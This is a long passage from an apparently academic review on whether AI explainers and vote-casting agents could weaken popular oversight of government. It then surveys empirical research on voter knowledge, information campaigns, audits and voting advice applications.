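Several of these worries combine into a larger argument that explainers could leave the forms of popular oversight in place while making them ineffective. The reconstruction below draws mainly on Danaher and on Lazar and Manuali. None of them states the argument in this form, and Lazar and Manuali would reject its conclusion as a general claim.

1. Popular oversight requires that citizens can contest decisions for reasons of their own.
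2. People who use an AI explainer cannot check its account of a policy.
3. Reliance on explainers erodes the skills and institutions that make checking possible.
4. A few firms, or the government itself, control the explainers.
5. Therefore, as reliance grows, public approval stops constraining the government.

Danaher criticises "algocracy", in which algorithms organise public decisions, such as whom to audit for tax evasion. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever space is free. The system is efficient, and everyone knows roughly what it is for, but no worker can find anything without it.

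Years before ChatGPT, he also considered giving each citizen a private AI assistant to make sense of such systems, but he saw three defects. Organisations with huge datasets would benefit more than individuals. Most people would depend on whoever built the assistant. They might also get the best results by just obeying it, as in the human-computer chess teams of the time, where top players were too inclined to second-guess the machine. Cheap chatbots have since reduced the first problem, but not the other two.

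Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about explainers. They want to keep language models out of formal decisions, where procedures must be simple, transparent and open to challenge. But they think models could help people look for information and argue in the informal public sphere by finding, translating and simplifying material. They did not trust the models of 2024 even with this, though they expected that developers could overcome the limitations.

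Danaher argues that people must be able to scrutinise the factors a system uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just know that it picks them out. He discusses a proposal by Crawford and Schultz that would give a taxpayer notice, a hearing at which she can see the evidence, and an appeal to an impartial judge. She could then fight the algorithm's result even if she could never follow the algorithm itself. Danaher objects that she and the judge would both depend on experts. They would, but she could bring her own expert to question the government's. Being able to contest a decision may therefore matter more than understanding the algorithm, and it is much less demanding for each citizen.

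Voters may need to understand even less to control politicians. In Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's model, a voter who knows only how well off he is can still restrain a politician. If governments facing such voters corrected their mistakes as often as governments facing voters with articulate objections, that would count against the premise as a claim about control, but not against Lafont's moral claim that people should be able to see themselves as authors of the laws they live under.

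Citizens have always depended on parties and the press for accounts they could not check. Danaher admits this but regards it as a compromise to escape if possible. In the opening chapter of the volume that contains Christiano's essay, Jane Mansbridge and her co-authors describe how news organisations expose each other's failures and partisans watch for their opponents' missteps. These checks make dependence on the press more bearable, although plenty of falsehoods survive. The comparison with AI therefore depends on whether anybody catches an explainer's errors. Researchers could test this by planting mistakes in its answers, linking each answer to the official text and counting how many users notice. The premise that an explainer's errors go uncaught would be doubtful if most users noticed, or if auditors and rivals found most real errors and users heard about them before voting.

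**Losing the ability to check.** In *Position*, a paper on AI and public deliberation, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI can remove obstacles without replacing judgement. It can summarise thousands of comments or translate a technical argument and still leave people to weigh what they read. They want AI to reduce the effort of getting information, but not the effort of thinking about it. This is a sensible aim for designers, but users may not cooperate. *Position* acknowledges that people may prefer validation to challenge.

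To test the claim about skills, researchers could give a random half of a group an explainer for a year, take it away, and then ask everyone to find the flaws in a campaign leaflet. If the former users did as well as the others, the claim would look wrong. For institutions, researchers could track whether local newspapers and civic groups lose readers and members fastest where people use explainers most.

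Control of explainers by a few owners matters because small slants add up. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, point out that even weak biases could shift political beliefs across a large body of users. But building a specialised political tool no longer takes a large company. For his doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used six ready-made models adapted to political data. A tenants' union and a landlords' association could each offer an explainer, much as parties once ran newspapers. If voters spread their questions across many such tools, with separate owners and different errors, the premise that a few control the explainers would be false. The number of tools on offer would not be enough to show this, since most could run on the same few underlying models.

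The conclusion follows from the four premises only if nothing else keeps the public's judgement independent. Direct experience helps people judge rent policy for themselves but hardly helps them judge policy on frontier AI, so the argument is more worrying for AI. If government measures were repeatedly defeated even though the leading explainers had presented them favourably, that would be good evidence that public approval still had force.

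### Software agents that vote for citizens

At the extreme, the software would predict a citizen's choice and cast her vote for her. Supporters of "augmented democracy" see this as a remedy for the way parties bundle policies together. A voter who likes one party's health policy and another's tax policy can't express both preferences with a single vote. Nobody has time to vote on hundreds of separate proposals, but a personal software agent could do so on each voter's behalf.

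Gudiño-Rosero tested the prediction step on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between two proposals at a time, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The six models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-3 8B, learned from some of these choices and predicted others. They tended to be more accurate than a rule that people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's. All six are old by late-2026 standards, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what current models could do.

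Lazar and Manuali object even to agents that work well. They argue that an agent trained on a survey treats its owner's preferences as fixed, whereas people who meet their opponents sometimes change their minds. Nor can the agent develop its owner's civic abilities. The losers would have little reason to accept a result they could not inspect. Politics would also lose the people who make proposals that could not be derived from a record of existing preferences.

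Lafont's minimal test concerns what a voter would choose on reflection and with the relevant information. A well-tested agent would seem to pass, since its owner would have excellent reason to expect it to vote as she would, but a survey records only what she chose on the day. An agent that perfectly imitates an uninformed voter will cast uninformed votes on many more questions. Its owner may also never find out what she has supported, which makes it hard for her to notice or correct a mistake.

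In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) describes how AI could also draft citizens' initiatives, organise signature collection and tailor the campaign to each voter. He calls this future "Automated Plebiscites". If personal AI agents then cast the votes, a law could pass without any citizen having read it.

A more cautious design would have the agent fill in a draft ballot, give its reasons and wait for the citizen to approve it. This safeguard works only if she reads the draft before approving it. If almost nobody changes the draft, the agent's predictions may be excellent or people may have stopped reading, and researchers cannot tell which from the approval rate alone. In a trial with mock ballots, they could check whether people are reading by occasionally filling in a vote that the citizen would clearly oppose and seeing whether she changes it.

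## What surveys and voting records show about voter knowledge

Brennan's argument for restricting the vote and the case for giving people AI explainers both depend partly on how badly ordinary people decide. Researchers have studied this since the 1940s by quizzing people about politics and comparing what they know with how they vote. Nearly all agree that most people know few details of policy, but they disagree about how much worse people vote as a result.

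### What people can answer

The political scientist Philip Converse published the best-known sceptical findings in 1964. In 1956, interviewers had asked a national sample of Americans what they liked and disliked about the parties and presidential candidates, and Converse sorted the respondents by how they judged politics. Only 2.5% relied on an abstract yardstick such as the difference between liberals and conservatives. Another 9% mentioned one but made little use of it or did not clearly understand it. The largest group, 42%, judged the parties by which groups they would help or hurt. About 24% mostly praised or blamed the parties for good or bad times, and 22.5% mentioned no policy.

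One man called himself a strong socialist because socialists stood up for working people, but he wanted to leave electric power and housing to private business. He had the socialist label as an information shortcut but did not know which policies it implied.

Interviewers also asked the same people the same policy questions every two years. On a typical question, about 65% took the same side both times, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin. If everyone either had a fixed opinion or answered at random, only 30% had an opinion. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, later blamed much of this instability on vague questions. *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems* (Wattenberg, 2019) found that many more Americans had well-developed political beliefs than in 2000, when researchers had last applied Converse's categories.

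For their 1996 book *What Americans Know About Politics and Why It Matters*, Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter collected more than 2,000 factual questions from 50 years of surveys. *An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics* (Delli Carpini, 2005) reports that only four in ten of the questions were answered correctly by more than half of respondents. Most people could define a veto and knew that the constitution guarantees trial by jury, but most did not know how much of the federal budget goes on defence or foreign aid. In 1992, 86% of likely voters knew that President Bush's dog was called Millie, but only 15% knew that both main candidates for president supported the death penalty.

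On average, people answered about half the questions on a 50-question quiz correctly. The best-informed 30% got more than 70% right, and the least-informed 30% got about 25%. In a 1989 survey, older white men with family incomes above $50,000 scored 65%, over two and a half times as much as young black women with family incomes below $20,000. Politicians therefore have less reason to fear that the second group will notice if they neglect it.

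Americans became more educated over the decades, but this did surprisingly little to raise these scores. In *Stability and Change in the U.S. Public's Knowledge of Politics*, Delli Carpini and Keeter (1991) asked 610 adults in 1989 the same 14 questions that surveys had used in the 1940s and 1950s. Scores rose by 4 to 15 points on eight questions, fell by 5 to 10 points on three and barely changed on the other three. The 1989 respondents did worse on most questions than people with the same level of education in the earlier surveys.

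People do notice some large political changes. In 1956 and 1960, about 20% of Americans thought the Democrats were the more liberal party on federal aid to minorities, and about as many thought the Republicans were. The parties then moved apart, and in 1964 and 1968 between 50% and 60% named the Democrats.

Recent scores look higher. *Highly engaged Americans know more about politics* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports how 5,195 adults answered four multiple-choice questions in September 2025. Of these adults, 86% knew that a tax on imported goods is a tariff, 80% recognised their governor's name, 73% knew which party controlled the Senate, and 73% knew which controlled the House. But multiple-choice questions are easier than recalling a name unaided, and tariffs had been in the news for months. In the group least active in public life, 41% answered all four questions correctly, compared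 with about 70% in the two most active groups.

### Whether the quizzes ask the right questions

Someone could get all four of Pew's questions right without knowing what rent control does. Barabas, Jerit and colleagues (2014) sort knowledge questions by whether they concern politics in general or a particular policy, and by whether the answer is long settled or recent. The examples in this table apply their scheme to California.

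| | Long-settled fact | Recent fact |
|---|---|---|
| General | How large a majority Congress needs to override a veto | Which party controls the Senate |
| About one policy | Which homes Costa-Hawkins exempts from local rent control | Who paid for the campaign against Proposition 33 |

Traditional quizzes draw mostly on the top row, but a voter deciding on a ballot measure mostly needs the knowledge in the bottom row, and may need very little of it. Lupia wrote in *Are the State’s Voters Up to the Task?*, a newspaper column about the vote to recall California's governor, that the state did not need policy experts, just voters who could find shortcuts that suited their outlook.

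Quiz scores also partly depend on things other than knowledge. People gave 11% to 24% more correct answers when researchers paid them for correct answers or gave them more time. Women are more likely than men to say they are unsure instead of guessing, which exaggerates the gap between men's and women's knowledge. Marking can be unreliable too. According to Econlib (2009), Lupia complained that markers for a leading election survey had rejected "Prime Minister of the United Kingdom" as a description of Tony Blair.

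Delli Carpini replies that voters who use shortcuts must still know enough to connect an endorsement with their own interests. Converse's socialist did not know enough to do this. Pew defends its questions as a good proxy for broader political knowledge, and they may well be. But the questions are useful here only if people who score badly vote differently than they would with more information.

### Five insurance measures in one election

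California's November 1988 election was a good natural test of this. Car insurance was expensive and quickly getting more expensive, the legislature was deadlocked, and voters faced five competing ballot measures. Proposition 103, supported by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, promised discounts for good drivers and a ban on redlining, which means treating customers worse because of where they live. Proposition 104, the insurers' own measure, would have introduced no-fault insurance and limited lawyers' fees. Lupia puts total spending at over $80 million. Insurers spent more than $65 million of that, including money they gave to groups that sounded as if they represented consumers. None of the measures had a party label.

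In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) asked voters leaving the polls how they had voted, gave them four questions about which measures would enact which policies, and asked what position they thought the insurance industry took on each measure. Lupia then compared well-informed voters who knew the industry's position with two groups who were badly informed about the measures, one that knew the industry's position and one that did not.

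Badly informed voters who knew the insurance industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed voters. On Proposition 103, the two groups differed by less than one percentage point, while badly informed voters who did not know the industry's position differed from well-informed voters by 49 points.

A later reanalysis of the same data found a flaw in how Lupia had measured knowledge. Each of the four questions listed all five measures, and voters ticked the ones they thought would enact a given policy. Lupia gave a point for each correct tick and each measure correctly left blank. Of the 20 boxes, 13 should have been blank, so someone who ticked nothing would have scored 13, above the threshold of 10 for being "well informed". Someone who ticked "don't know" got no points for that question. In simulations, about half of the people who guessed counted as well informed.

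The reanalysis instead added a point for each correct tick and subtracted one for each wrong tick, so only about 5% of guessers passed. The table shows by how many percentage points each badly informed group's vote differed from that of well-informed voters who knew the industry's position.

| Measure | Knew the industry's position, original scale | Did not know it, original scale | Knew the industry's position, corrected scale | Did not know it, corrected scale |
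|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
| Proposition 101 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Proposition 103 | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| Proposition 104 | 0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

On average, the gap for badly informed voters who knew the industry's position rises from about 1 point to 6, still far below the 26 points for those who did not. The reanalysis also covered a group that Lupia had left out, people who knew what the measures did but not where the insurers stood. Their average gap was 16 points. Knowing the industry's position therefore went with a larger reduction in the gap than knowing the measures' contents did, although the comparison slightly favours this result because everyone in the benchmark group also knew the position.

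Voting like informed people is useful only if those people voted well, which the poll did not test. Shortcuts are also not always available. Lupia's 1991 dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, in which he first used the insurance survey, found that voters who lack certain information can reasonably choose the option that leads to the result they like least. He concluded that wealthy interests can exploit this.

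### Proposition 7 and what voters wanted

Lupia compared voters with one another but did not ask what each of them wanted. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins did ask, in a November 2008 exit poll in San Diego that they report in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*. Student volunteers asked every other voter leaving 13 polling places for an interview, and about half, 1,002 people, agreed. The measure they studied was Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to get half of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025.

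Early in the interview, the students asked whether people favoured a substantial increase in renewable power even if it raised electricity rates. Several minutes later they asked how people had voted on the measure. They also asked three factual questions about it: what percentage it required, whether it limited increases in energy bills (it did not), and which side the gas and electric companies were on (they opposed it). Of the voters, 2.4% answered all three factual questions correctly, and just over a third answered none correctly.

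Neither the facts nor the companies' position detectably affected whether people voted in line with their stated preference. About 26% voted against their preference. Most of them favoured renewable power but voted no, which Burnett and colleagues interpret as a sign that voters tend to reject complicated measures when in doubt.

This is weak evidence that knowledge is useless. At most about two dozen people knew all three facts, so the estimates were very imprecise and a large effect could easily have been missed. Among supporters of renewable power, the predicted share voting yes was 62% for those who knew all three facts and 36% for those who knew only the two about the measure's content, but even this 26-point difference was not statistically significant.

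The benchmark is also doubtful. A voter could want more renewable power and still think Proposition 7 was a bad way to get it, in which case voting no was not a mistake. Voters with more education or more general political knowledge were more likely to vote no. Some people may also have forgotten the facts after using them to decide, since the 50% figure was on the ballot they had just filled in.

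Burnett and colleagues suggest putting more information on the ballot, in the style of a nutrition label, so that voters can read it as they vote.

### Learning during a campaign

Exit polls measure knowledge once, so they cannot show whether people learn from a campaign. Fenger (2026), in *Policy-specific information and voter competence in direct democracy*, used surveys from four Danish referendums on the European Union, each of which questioned the same people before and after the vote. The referendums concerned membership in 1972, a common patent court in 2014, cooperation on justice in 2015 and defence in 2022. Each survey asked the same four to seven factual questions about the proposal both times.

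Average scores started below 50% in every case and rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, a relative gain of 29% to 61%. People with less education and less interest in EU politics started with lower scores but learned about as much as the others. By the end, they often knew as much as the more educated and interested voters had known at the start.

Press coverage explained more of the difference. Fenger had coders count how many articles in a sample from five national newspapers mentioned each fact in the six weeks before each vote. In three of the four referendums, knowledge rose roughly 10 points more for the facts that the papers covered most. The difference was smaller in 2015.

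These are the most encouraging figures in this literature because Fenger measured the relevant knowledge and followed the same people over time. They do not show that the learning changed any votes. The study also had no comparison group that missed the campaign, and being asked a question once can prompt people to look up the answer. Denmark has strong public broadcasters and frequent referendums, and its voters considered one proposal at a time. A Californian with ten measures on the ballot may learn much less about each.

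### Simulating an informed electorate

In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted in the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had all been well informed. He used national surveys in which interviewers had rated how much each respondent seemed to know about politics.

Let *w* be a voter's level of information, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let *x* stand for her characteristics, such as age, income, race and religion. Bartels estimated two sets of weights on those characteristics, *a* for fully informed voters and *b* for uninformed ones. The probability that she votes Republican is then

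Φ[*w*(*a*·*x*) + (1 − *w*)(*b*·*x*)]

where Φ converts a score into a probability between 0 and 1. To simulate an informed electorate, he set *w* to 1 for everyone and left their characteristics unchanged. Suppose that 80% of well-informed union members vote for the Democrat but only 60% of uninformed ones do. The simulation would give an uninformed union member an 80% chance of voting for the Democrat, other things being equal.

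For the average voter, the simulated probability differed from the actual one by about 10 percentage points. Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out across the electorate. Sitting presidents did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better, which is enough to change the winner of a close election. This is evidence against the idea that shortcuts make everyone vote as if fully informed, or that the remaining mistakes are independent, as Condorcet's theorem requires.

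On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan considers such simulations a good answer to Lupia because they suggest that knowledge has large and systematic effects on what people want from government. But the method assumes that an uninformed voter, once informed, would vote like informed people who share her recorded characteristics. Those people may differ from her in ways the survey did not record. Delli Carpini reports that well-informed women are more supportive than other women of programmes to protect women's rights. Learning about politics may show women what they stand to gain, or women who already care about their rights may follow politics more closely. If the second explanation is right, informing the other women would change little.

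The exit polls have the same problem. A Californian who disliked insurers in 1988 had a reason both to find out which measures the industry supported and to vote against them. She might have voted the same way without knowing the industry's position. Other people may learn who shares their position only after deciding how to vote. Adjusting for age, education or party removes some of these alternative explanations but never all. To find out how a piece of information affects votes, researchers have to give it to people chosen at random and compare their votes with those of people who didn't receive it.

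### Judging governments by results

Voters who cannot follow a policy might still hold governments to account by removing those that produce bad results. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Achen and Bartels argue that voters do this badly. In what they call blind retrospection, voters punish whoever is in office when life gets worse, even if the government had nothing to do with it. Achen and Bartels estimate that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet.

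Achen and Bartels's most famous example dates from July 1916, when sharks killed four people in New Jersey and frightened holidaymakers away from its beaches. President Woodrow Wilson could have done little about the attacks. They found that his vote share in the beach counties that November was about three percentage points lower than his earlier results and the rest of the state would suggest.

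Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall challenged this in 2018. Using records of fatal shark attacks and county election results across the United States from 1872 to 2012, they found no convincing evidence that attacks generally hurt the president's party. They also showed that the New Jersey result shrank when they made other reasonable choices, such as including different counties. Achen and Bartels replied that most attacks do not ruin a region's summer income, so the national average is weak evidence about 1916. That is plausible, but the evidence for their claim then comes from only a handful of counties in one election, which is too little to support it strongly.

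Punishing a government after a disaster can also be sensible. Even if nobody could have prevented a flood, voters can see how well officials respond to it. Voters' failure to reward preparation is more troubling. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A law to prevent AI disasters would have the same difficulty winning voters' support for the party that passed it.

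### Whether people know what they do not know

Ignorance does less harm when people recognise it, since they can then ask someone or abstain. Psychologists have found that people tend to think they understand how everyday things such as zips and toilets work until they have to explain them, an effect known as the illusion of explanatory depth.

Philip Fernbach and colleagues extended the idea to politics in 2013. They asked Americans how well they understood policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, had them explain step by step how one would work, and then asked again. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain, and their opinions became more moderate. Listing reasons for their opinion did not have the same effect. In another experiment, people who had tried to explain a policy were less willing to donate to a group that shared their view of it.

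Only part of this result has been replicated. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated two of the experiments in 2021, with about 1,050 people across three preregistered studies. People reported understanding a policy less after trying to explain it, but their opinions did not become more moderate. It seems, then, that people can realise they do not understand a policy and still hold just as strong a view of it.

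People seem more modest about politics in general. *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Alexander Hall and Kevin Smith of whether the least competent people overrate themselves most. Over five years, 1,985 students in an introductory politics course took a 42-question test and rated their own knowledge from 0 to 10. They scored about 60% on average and gave themselves modest ratings. About a third took the test before rating themselves. They rated themselves no lower than the others did, so they apparently learned nothing new about their own knowledge from the test.

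Hall and Smith measured overconfidence by comparing students' rank on the test with their rank in confidence. This can show whether weak students rate themselves as highly as strong ones, but not whether the class as a whole is overconfident. Students in a politics course may also be unusually aware of how much they have to learn. Hall and Smith think the wording matters too, because people asked to estimate their score on a particular test often assume they beat the average.

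In surveys of the wider public, people also tend to admit what they don't know. On Pew's four questions, no more than 10% of any group chose a wrong answer to any question, and the less active groups gave fewer correct answers mostly because more of them said they were not sure. In Pew Research Center's *Americans say keeping up with key news topics is crucial* (2026), 24% of adults called themselves extremely or very informed about economic and tax policies, and 15% said the same about federal regulation of technology and media companies. On that regulation, 17% said they got no information at all. Many people would therefore have a reason to consult an explainer about the AI bills, but those who wrongly believe they already understand a bill are less likely to do so.

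## Experiments that gave voters information without AI

Long before chatbots, researchers gave information to randomly chosen voters and tested whether it changed their votes. They have used leaflets, text messages, plain summaries and online voting tools, and governments have sometimes created similar experiments by accident. The results provide a baseline for AI explainers, which would have to work better than a leaflet to be worth the effort.

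### Leaflets and text messages about incumbents

The largest of these tests is Metaketa I, a group of trials that separate research teams designed together so they could pool the results. They planned seven trials in six countries but completed six in five countries, because practical problems stopped the one in India. In each trial, researchers privately gave individual voters accurate, nonpartisan information about politicians by leaflet, text message or video in the two months before an election.

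| Trial | Subject of the information |
|---|---|
| Benin | How active the voter's representative was in the National Assembly, compared with other deputies |
| Brazil | Whether auditors had rejected the mayor's accounts |
| Burkina Faso | The quality of local public services |
| Mexico | Wrongdoing in municipal government |
| Uganda, first trial | Candidates' policy positions and professional experience |
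| Uganda, second trial | Irregularities in local budgets |

Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, analysed 24,007 individual observations from the six trials. Most teams had asked voters what they believed about the politician, to determine whether the information would be good or bad news to them. These beliefs were almost unrelated to the facts, with a correlation of 0.05, so voters had plenty to learn.

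The information still had no detectable effect on votes. Reported support for the incumbent was 0.6 percentage points higher after good news and 0.4 points higher after bad news, which was expected to lower it. Chance could easily explain both differences. Dunning and colleagues also ran the analysis in 18,886 ways, and bad news had a significant effect on votes in only 0.6% of them.

The information probably left votes unchanged because, on average, it did not change how honest or hard-working voters thought the politicians were. Voters' understanding of the information also varied a lot between trials, and in some trials voters may have taken in little of it. The trials are therefore strong evidence against a type of campaign that donors often pay for, but weaker evidence about what voters do with information they have absorbed.

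### Random audits in Brazil

Audits in Brazil produced a very different result. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about ten days to check how it had spent federal money. The government then put a summary of each audit's findings online and gave it to the media. Because the lottery determined when each town was audited, some towns learned about their mayor's record before the October 2004 election and others only afterwards.

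*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared towns audited before an election with towns audited after it, using 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand again. On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to whether the mayor won re-election. But the findings mattered. About 53% of mayors won when a pre-election audit had found no corruption, and only about 20% won when it had found three violations. In towns audited after the election, the rate was close to 40% regardless of what the auditors later found. Voters seem to have expected some corruption, so they rewarded mayors who turned out cleaner than that and punished those who turned out worse.

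In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, each extra violation cut a mayor's chance of re-election by seven percentage points. The evidence for this is weaker than the study's fame suggests. The estimate excludes 11 municipalities with more than five violations, and even then it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Including them, a straight-line estimate is about half as large and could easily be due to chance, although an estimate that allows for a curve shows a statistically significant fall of 18 percentage points at three violations.

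Local radio seems to have mattered a great deal. In towns with one station, an audit report of two violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while a clean report raised it by 17. Towns with radio were not chosen at random, so they may have differed in other ways, but the pattern held after Ferraz and Finan controlled for education, population and political competition. Rival candidates also spread the news. In the small city of Viçosa, the challenger publicised the audit with pamphlets and a large screen in the centre of town, and the mayor lost by 200 votes.

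### Why audits might work where leaflets failed

The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. A small shift in votes can greatly change a mayor's chance of winning a close race. Ferraz and Finan estimated that each extra violation cut the mayor's margin of victory by 3.4 points, which requires only 1.7% of voters to switch to the main rival. The Metaketa trials could not rule out an effect that small, because their 95% confidence interval for bad news ran from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 3.5.

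The way the information reached people may explain more. Like the federal audits, Metaketa's Brazilian trial gave voters much the same kind of information, about a mayor's mishandling of public money, but it told them one at a time. When the news is on the radio, each voter knows that her neighbours have heard it too, rivals can campaign on it, and the mayor has to answer. Three Metaketa teams tested whether publicity matters by also giving the information in public. Good news then had a large and significant effect, but bad news did not. A single trial produced most of the difference, so this evidence is only suggestive.

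Politicians also had no time to react to a leaflet that went out weeks before the vote, whereas press coverage lasts for years and they expect it. Snyder and Strömberg (2010), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, studied its effects on members of the US House of Representatives. They used differences in how closely newspaper markets match congressional districts. A newspaper writes more about a representative when more of its readers live in her district, and how well the boundaries match is largely accidental. Simply comparing well-covered members with obscure ones would be misleading, because interesting politicians attract reporters.

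In Snyder and Strömberg's 2008 working paper, moving from the worst match to the best made voters about 28 percentage points more likely to be able to name a House candidate, roughly the same effect as moving from a grade-school education to some college. The result held when they looked only at counties that redistricting had moved to a different district. People in well-matched areas knew no more than others about their senators or about which party controlled Congress. This is good evidence that the coverage was responsible, because a general interest in politics would have improved those answers too.

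Representatives with more coverage testified more often at congressional hearings and voted with their party less, and their areas received more federal money. Snyder and Strömberg interpret this as a sign that these representatives worked harder for their constituents. The benefit to the country is less clear, because federal money spent in one district comes from taxpayers in all of them.

The mayors whom Brazilian voters judged in 2004 had spent most of the audited money before the audit programme began, so that election could reveal little about whether mayors are less corrupt when they expect audits. A 2018 study by Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan tested this and found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%. They attributed most of the reduction to mayors' fear of legal and other penalties outside elections, so pressure from voters may explain only a little of it.

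By default, an AI explainer informs one person in private, so it is more like a Metaketa leaflet than a radio station. Its advantage over the leaflet is that the person has asked for the information. Politicians might also behave better if they expected millions of voters to check their records this way, but a trial that gives a chatbot to a few thousand people for a week could not detect that effect.

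### Policy details and party cues

The Metaketa experiments gave voters information about politicians. Information about the policy itself might have more effect, particularly on voters who would otherwise rely on party cues, which are signals of which party supports or opposes a policy. Two simple explanations for why people follow these cues are that they know too little about the policy and that they don't bother to think about it.

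Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested both explanations in two large experiments with American adults. Some participants received facts about a policy, and others had to put more mental effort into their answers. The facts reduced the influence of party cues, but the extra effort had no measurable effect. This would make sense if people rely on party cues mainly because they lack information, since they can't learn what is in a bill by thinking harder about it.

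NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that the size of the effect varied by issue. It also notes that the effect is hard to interpret, because some people may use the details to form their own view and others to work out what their side would think. A voter who learns that a bill caps rents may support it because she wants lower rents or because it sounds like something her party would propose. Researchers could distinguish these motives by testing policies that cut across party lines.

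The finding fits earlier work. Chong (2019) reported on a London School of Economics blog that parties had less influence when people knew a policy's consequences, and he urged journalists to cover the likely effects of policies more than the partisan fight over them. People also seem to respond to arguments despite party loyalty. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, showed Americans 48 messages on 24 issues, sometimes along with the opposing view of their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden. The leader's view often moved people more than the message did, but the researchers found no evidence that it made people respond less to the message, so the two influences seem to add together.

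An explainer that tells a voter what a bill would do is therefore more promising than one that only urges her to think carefully.

### Plain language, comprehension and trust

Voters also have to understand the information. In late 2017 the Bank of England, which sets interest rates in the United Kingdom, began publishing its quarterly Inflation Report in layers. The top layer is a short summary in everyday words with pictures, and readers who want more can go on to the technical text.

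David Bholat and colleagues tested this approach in an online experiment published in 2019. They showed British adults different versions of the summary and asked them questions about it. People understood the new visual summary better than the traditional one. Another version, which related inflation and interest rates to people's own lives, improved comprehension further and increased trust in the Bank's message.

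Better comprehension is clearly a benefit, but more trust is a benefit only if the source deserves it. In Lupia's model, the two grounds for trust are knowledge and shared interests, and friendly prose is not evidence of either. A central bank with a poor forecasting record could publish summaries in the same style. A useful follow-up experiment would give people equally readable summaries from sources with good and bad records, show them those records, and test whether trust rose only for the sources with good ones.

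Plain language also helps people vote the way they intend. In a study that Janice Redish and colleagues published in 2010, 45 Americans each filled in two mock ballots and made fewer mistakes on the one with plain instructions than on the one with traditional instructions. But clear instructions don't help people decide which way to vote, and even an accurate summary of Proposition 33 could mislead by leaving out the forecast of higher rents for some tenants. Someone has to choose what to leave out, and in Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review a panel of ordinary voters does this.

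### Voting advice applications

A voting advice application ranks parties or candidates by how closely they agree with a user's opinions on a set of policy proposals, typically 25 or 30. More than half of voters used one before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Conventional applications follow fixed rules and cannot answer questions, though developers have since built chatbot versions.

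Jacobs, Matthieu and Walgrave (2026), in *Vote advice applications increase young users’ ideological knowledge*, tested whether such tools teach anything about politics in general. In April 2024 they randomly assigned 2,308 people aged 16 to 30 in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, to receive a standard tool, a youth version or neither. Participants then read about an invented party and said how far left or right it was on economic and on cultural questions.

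The control group placed the party correctly 65.8% of the time, users of the standard tool 66.3% and users of the youth version 69.6%. Only the youth version's gain was statistically significant, and the test looked only for improvements. That version explained the current law and difficult terms and gave arguments for and against each proposal. It also had livelier graphics and some different questions, so it is unclear which of these changes helped.

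Jacobs and colleagues measured this knowledge right after people used the tool, so they did not test retention, meaning what a person still knows without the source at hand. They also followed the control group through the campaign. Members of that group who chose to use a voting tool scored somewhat higher after the election than those who did not, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for other differences between users and non-users.

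*Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, by Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues, provides better evidence on retention. For the UK general election of July 2024, the researchers randomly sent half of about 3,350 voters to the tool WhoGetsMyVote. The other half answered the same 25 policy questions but did not see how the tool ranked the parties for them. The researchers therefore knew which party ranked first for each voter, and could measure whether seeing the ranking moved voters towards that party.

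| Effect on views of the top-ranked party | Straight after use | About 3 days later | After the election, about 13 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close it seemed on policy (0 to 10) | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Likelihood of ever voting for it (0 to 10) | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Planned or actual vote for it (percentage points) | +3.7 | +3.0 | +1.6, not significant |

About a third of the effect on perceived closeness remained after two weeks. The tool changed few votes overall, but previously undecided people were 6.7 points more likely to vote for their top-ranked party. It had no detectable effect on turnout.

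Earlier experiments had mostly found no effect on party preferences, which Germann and colleagues attribute to how the effect was measured. Researchers usually did not know what advice people had received, so they counted how many changed their minds. But a tool can persuade some users to switch parties and reassure others about their existing choice. When Germann and colleagues counted switches in their own data, the effect they had found disappeared.

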